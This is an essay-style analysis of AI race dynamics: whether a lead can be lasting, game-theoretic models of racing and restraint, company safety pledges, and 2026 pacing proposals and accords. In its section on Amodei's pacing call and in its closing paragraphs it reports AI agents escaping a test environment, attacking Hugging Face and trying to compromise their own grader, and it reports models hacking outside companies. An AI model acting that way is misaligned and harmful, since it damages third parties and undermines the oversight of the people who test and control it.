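Some technologies are hard for rivals to copy. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest chip patterns, where leaders have stayed ahead for decades. Those leads come from factories, huge investments and skills that people learn only by doing the work. If progress in AI depends mainly on chips, a lead in AI could last longer than the history of o1 suggests.

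Arbel and Tokson accept that self-improving AI is the best case for a durable lead, but they say such a lead requires exponential growth, which they doubt because research usually meets diminishing returns. A leader needs faster than exponential growth to pull away, because a percentage lead only stays the same when growth is exponential (φ = 1). Arbel and Tokson also expect rivals to catch up soon after their own systems start improving themselves. That doesn't follow if φ is above 1, because a rival that starts on the same growth path later keeps falling further behind.

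### How large the gaps are

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, between January and May 2026. Epoch AI also finds that the most capable model has come from the United States at every point since 2023. Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

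Stanford University's AI Index, by contrast, describes the gap between American and Chinese models as "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). It reports that the lead has changed several times since early 2025 and that the American advantage was only 2.7 percent in March 2026. The two results differ partly because they use different units. If top scores rise by about 5 percent a year, a 2.7 percent gap equals more than six months of progress.

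Even a gap measured in months depends on the method, because scores rise in jumps as developers release new models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that matching the lagging model to the next frontier model above or below it misjudges the gap in one direction or the other. An analyst can instead fit a smooth line through each side's releases. The best score on Epoch AI's index had been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that pace an 8-point gap would take seven months to close, not four. Either progress in early 2026 was unusually fast or the jumps distort the comparison.

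The leading laboratories are closer to each other. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, 2026, scored 174 on the index, five points above the previous record, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Epoch AI, November 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That gap is about four months of progress at the usual pace. On November 17 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the new record. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first that month.

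These figures don't settle whether a developer could pull away. They cover only models that outsiders can test, so a laboratory could have a larger lead internally. A steady seven-month gap is also compatible with a lead in capability that is about to become very large, because the delay stays constant at every value of φ when nobody copies. A better warning sign would be the leader's capability growing by more each month.

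### How much AI research AI does

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Claude also wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, according to a securities filing that Infobae described in October.

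These shares are a weaker measure of speed than they seem. If AI did 26 percent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 90 percent it would go ten times as fast, but writing code is only one part of research, and laboratories also have to wait for computing power and experimental results.

The rise from under 1 to 26 percent in six months suggests that the feedback from AI to AI research is getting stronger. It doesn't show whether φ is above 1, because research may also be getting harder. Burtsev notes that existing evidence doesn't establish the value of any of the three quantities in the reproduction number, and Conitzer (2026) argues in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that we lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes.

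### Whether a lead would be decisive

A developer could pull far ahead in capability without being able to dominate anyone. Mateusz, of the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the United States failed to impose its aims in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, although it was far stronger than its opponents. To be decisive, an advantage over China would also have to be usable without causing unacceptable moral harm.

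Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects the advantage to be large enough for the leaders to pull away for good. In "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he predicts that the leaders' economies will grow by tens of percent a year, along with millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. If one economy grows by 30 percent a year and another by 3 percent, the ratio of their sizes increases about tenfold in a decade.

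Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle, because a weaker country can still threaten to destroy a few cities. Arbel and Tokson note that many Chinese nuclear systems have no network connection through which an AI could attack them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence's attempts to find submarines or stop missiles. The paper adds that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make governments quick to shoot in a crisis.

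### What a decisive prize would mean for states

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if the prize were decisive, racing for it would defeat its own purpose. They accept the two assumptions behind the case for racing, that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and care most about survival. They draw three consequences from these assumptions.

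A rival that expected to lose everything would have reason to attack the leader's data centers before the project finished. If the rival could steal the technology, as Soviet spies did with the bomb, racing would not win the leader a lasting lead. Losing control of the AI would also be more likely and more harmful. A gradual advance would spread to other states, so only a very rapid one could be decisive, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. The few people who controlled such a system would also have a decisive advantage over their own country, which undermines the aim of protecting democracy.

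Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is at least 11 percent likely to do the same.

But Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state that cares about survival races. The state sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that its rival will build it if the state holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so racing is the smaller risk. If inspections cut the chance of the rival building it to 5 percent, holding back would be safer, which is why Katzke and Futerman want an agreement that each side can verify.

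Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organization RAND, are less optimistic. Two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI gets A and the second gets B. A country at the baseline pace beats an accelerating rival with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c. Accelerating against a rival at the baseline pace pays if

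(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, so the left-hand side is 0.2 × 80 = 16. If c is below 16, each country accelerates whatever the other does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is above 16, there are two equilibria, one in which both countries stay at the baseline pace and one in which both accelerate. Once one country accelerates, c is already lost, so the other gains 16 by accelerating too, even if c stands for human extinction.

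Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in every round until somebody builds AGI. The prize matters less when it is unlikely to arrive in any one round, and each country can restrain the other by threatening to accelerate for good if the other does. If AGI is far enough off, this threat works as long as both countries earn more in the meantime at the baseline pace than they would if both accelerated. Restraint is therefore hardest when AGI seems close. Abraham and colleagues expect incentives to favor acceleration until the countries share an understanding of the risks and can check on each other.

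In the moratorium model of Roussel and colleagues, self-interest can favor a pause. This seems to contradict RAND's model, but the two agree about mutual restraint. Putting Roussel's odds for two evenly matched states, with a decisiveness of 10, into RAND's formula for a winner-takes-all race gives an x of 0.18, and a pause holds once the expected cost of racing alone reaches 32 percent of the prize. Roussel's own formula gives the same threshold.

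RAND's and Roussel's models differ on whether a country can reduce the danger by pausing while its rival keeps racing. In RAND's model, restraint by one country leaves the shared cost unchanged. In Roussel's, only the winner's carelessness matters, so pausing alone can prevent a disaster and is worthwhile if the disaster would be bad enough. RAND's assumption would be more realistic if several dangerous projects ran at once.

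A large lead changes the outcome in Roussel's model. If the leader wins 88 percent of the time when both states make the same choice, both race as long as the loss from a disaster is less than about 1.4 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.4 and 3.6 times, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, but the laggard races, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Roussel and colleagues call this Subversion. Above 3.6 times, both pause without needing to trust each other. So a leader that has pulled away has good reason to stop, and the laggard is the obstacle to both stopping. In the model, the laggard cannot attack, which is the response that worries Katzke and Futerman most.

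The three analyses also differ in how bad they assume a disaster would be. Katzke and Futerman assume it would be as bad as conquest and likely enough to outweigh the prize for winning, while the other two don't specify how bad it would be. Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls, expert statements and new safety institutes as evidence that governments increasingly take the danger seriously, though they accept that competition still dominates. But polls are weak evidence of what a government would do if it thought a rival was about to win.

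All three analyses depend on how much better it is to be first. Copying makes second place more valuable. If B in the RAND example rises from 20 to 80, the gain from accelerating falls from 16 to 4, and a much smaller shared danger would make mutual restraint stable. But both sides accelerating would still be an equilibrium, so two governments that each expected the other to accelerate could still race, even if first place were worth little more than second.

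## What AI developers promise to do when a rival is close

Several AI companies have published promises about how they will act in a race, and some of these depend on how close a rival is. A company can usually drop such a promise without anyone else's agreement, so it matters whether the promise still applies when a rival is ahead, level or behind, and whether outsiders can check that the company keeps it.

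### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It was worried about the last stage of AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI said it would work out the details case by case, but that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

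OpenAI's promise to join a safety-minded rival that is ahead assumes a race with a single finish line, and it fits Armstrong's model well. In that model, when every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader cuts its precautions because the runner-up might overtake it. If the runner-up joins the leader instead, the leader no longer has that reason to cut them. But the leader has to believe in advance that this will happen, and OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival was safety-minded and how likely it was to succeed. The promise also applies only when OpenAI is behind.

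A later post, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, lists the clause among the company's attempts to align its incentives with a good outcome. In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that omit the clause, according to Euronews (2026). That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the solution was to share the technology so widely that nobody has the ring. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that in November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, rejected "a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner".

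OpenAI has thus gone from expecting one winner to expecting a market with several successful companies. If the race has no finish, a company that is behind never reaches the point at which it should step aside. But the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so it is unclear whether the company considers itself bound by it.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they require. All three have made some of their requirements depend on competitors. They revise these frameworks often, so current versions may differ from those described here.

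Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promises to first confirm that the danger has changed, to announce the adjustment, and to check that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind says that some safeguards do little for society unless every relevant developer adopts them, and that its own adoption may depend on what the others do.

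Anthropic promised in 2023 not to train models beyond certain capability levels until it had adequate safeguards. It dropped that unconditional promise in its February 2026 Responsible Scaling Policy. The company now promises to delay development if it considers itself the leader and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant.

The reasoning behind these clauses is that once one company has released a dangerous model, a second adds little danger. That is true if the most reckless company determines the danger for everyone, as in Polborn's model. It is less convincing if each company can have its own accidents, and the incidents of 2026 involved models from at least four companies.

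OpenAI's clause is easier to check than the others, because outsiders can see a rival's release and OpenAI has to announce its response. Anthropic's promise depends on its own view of whether it is ahead. OpenAI promises to step aside only when it is behind, and Anthropic promises to delay only when it is ahead, so neither promise covers developers that are level. In the full-knowledge version of Armstrong's model, rivals are most reckless when they are level, and the leading companies were about level in November 2026.

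### The call to pace the frontier

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a slowdown for the whole industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems.

According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* (2026), about 1,200 agents escaped their test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to compromise the system that was grading them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

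In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit organization, had published an open letter calling for a six-month halt, and Elon Musk was among its signatories. Amodei thinks this made little sense at the time, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Now, he argues, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps:

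- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside experts lasting access, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

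Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its rivals did, but the other two steps depend on other parties. Amodei also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. So he wants American companies to slow down together without losing the race with China.

Other company heads answered within a day or so, as The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports. Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct and pointed to his own proposal for a standards body. Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported independent auditors but did not want a handful of companies in control. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk wrote "Dario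 is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. Holding them back would not slow the race inside the laboratories.

### Does pacing protect the leaders?

Critics doubted the companies' motives. David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it, and compared the demand for regulation to blackmail. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the leading companies' plans "a cartel by any other name". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the rules would be too expensive for newcomers.

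These critics show that the leaders have an interest in pacing, but they don't show whether pacing would make AI safer. In Gan's model, a common rule raises the laboratories' joint value and lowers the risk of disaster, so a self-interested company and one worried about disaster would both ask for it.

The effect on newcomers depends on the kind of rule. A limit on speed at the frontier restricts the leaders first. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up, which favors it over the incumbents. Audits and evaluators, however, cost a small company a larger share of its income. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as an evaluator. A start-up could not pay that much, although it would presumably need less checking.

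That payment also raises doubts about independence. The American Conservative makes a similar complaint about METR, the nonprofit Amodei names as a possible evaluator. One of METR's funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. This is a conflict of interest, but the article does not show that it affected any of METR's findings. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf makes the stronger objection that the bank supervisors Amodei uses as a precedent are effective because the government can punish a bank.

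### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On September 29, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the one-page text. Each company agrees to four layers of control:

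- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and prevent it from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether these controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The companies also agree to meet regularly to set standards, and they accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. These duties don't depend on what rivals do, so on paper they apply whether a company is ahead or behind. But the accord is not legally enforceable, and Trump called it only "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not provide for a common auditor or a single testing method, so two companies could pass audits of very different strictness. The accord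 also doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI, and in Gan's model, laboratories that must do more for safety race faster.

Trump described the race very differently from OpenAI. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* reports that he said at the signing, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins," and that there would probably be no second place. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

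The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026). The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign, nor did Google and Meta, two of the companies most likely to be level with a signatory.

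### When a promise to slow down may be illegal

A joint promise would be more useful than several separate ones, but American antitrust law makes it risky. The law firm Holland & Knight explains that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a deal between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions protect it only in part. Amodei therefore asked for a waiver that would let laboratories discuss joint limits. Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse.

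On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company. They allege that the leaders' public statements in favor of slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, as the Associated Press reported that month in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. But Altman made no promise about speed in his reply and committed OpenAI only to admitting evaluators.

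The suit points to a difficulty for pacing, though. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm holds back as long as the other does and races otherwise. Firms that keep prices high without a written contract rely on the same kind of threat. A court would have to look at the purpose of the restraint to tell the two apart, and companies that fear a lawsuit may prefer vague promises that don't depend on what their rivals do.

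### Two proposals on one day

On November 30, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a more detailed plan. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing itself. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones. The government could also block the training or release of models that passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Such a law would bind every company under American jurisdiction, whatever its place in the race.

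OpenAI also proposed common thresholds that companies would cross only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. The first would concern whether people can still monitor what a model does. To measure capability, OpenAI suggested combining other tests with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 4 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations.

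OpenAI argues for common standards because a laboratory that slows down on its own can't know whether the others are doing the same. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the plan doesn't specify who would verify the limits or what would happen to a company that broke them. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code.

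### What the companies have done

The best evidence that competition has shortened safety testing is an April 2025 Financial Times report that some testers had less than a week to check a new OpenAI model, compared with six months for GPT-4, which came out in 2023. The shorter times are well supported, but the reason for them is disputed. The newspaper's unnamed sources blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI credited more efficient methods, including automated tests.

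In 2026 OpenAI also paused training of its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little more than two weeks before releasing it to a limited group. On September 28 it halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. About seven weeks later, a successor matched the best model in the world. OpenAI has said that pausing hurts its competitive position, but it resumed quickly enough to stay among the leading developers. These pauses also followed a serious incident in its own systems, so they are better evidence of how a company acts after an embarrassment than of how companies act in general.

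On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining, the first stage of training its next model, from November to January, and longer if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by then. No particular incident prompted the delay. Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent that day, which gives little reason to think investors believed it was giving up the lead.

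Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, uses a model from the AI Futures Project to estimate how much these measures would slow AI progress. The postponement would delay dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue in the meantime. This is probably a slight underestimate. Anthropic also agreed to try waiting 14 days before using a new model for AI research. If it did this throughout the takeoff, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months. These estimates depend on a model of a process nobody has observed, but it seems right that slowing every round of self-improvement should achieve more than a single postponement.

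METR, which reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated in November that the ability of the company's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

The most serious charges are still allegations. Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on resigning from Anthropic in September that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Basu describes a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed safety concerns raised inside the company, and that some months later its models hacked into other systems. Neither account shows that a rival's progress caused a particular decision. Showing that would require internal records that the public hasn't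 seen.

Outside evaluators are gaining access to AI models, but that access is still partial. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US Commerce Department's AI center evaluate their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* finds that the laboratories are giving them less access than promised, partly to protect trade secrets. Without such access, outsiders depend on what companies choose to disclose. Google's Gemini hacked into three companies during a test in May 2026, and Google reported it in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it.
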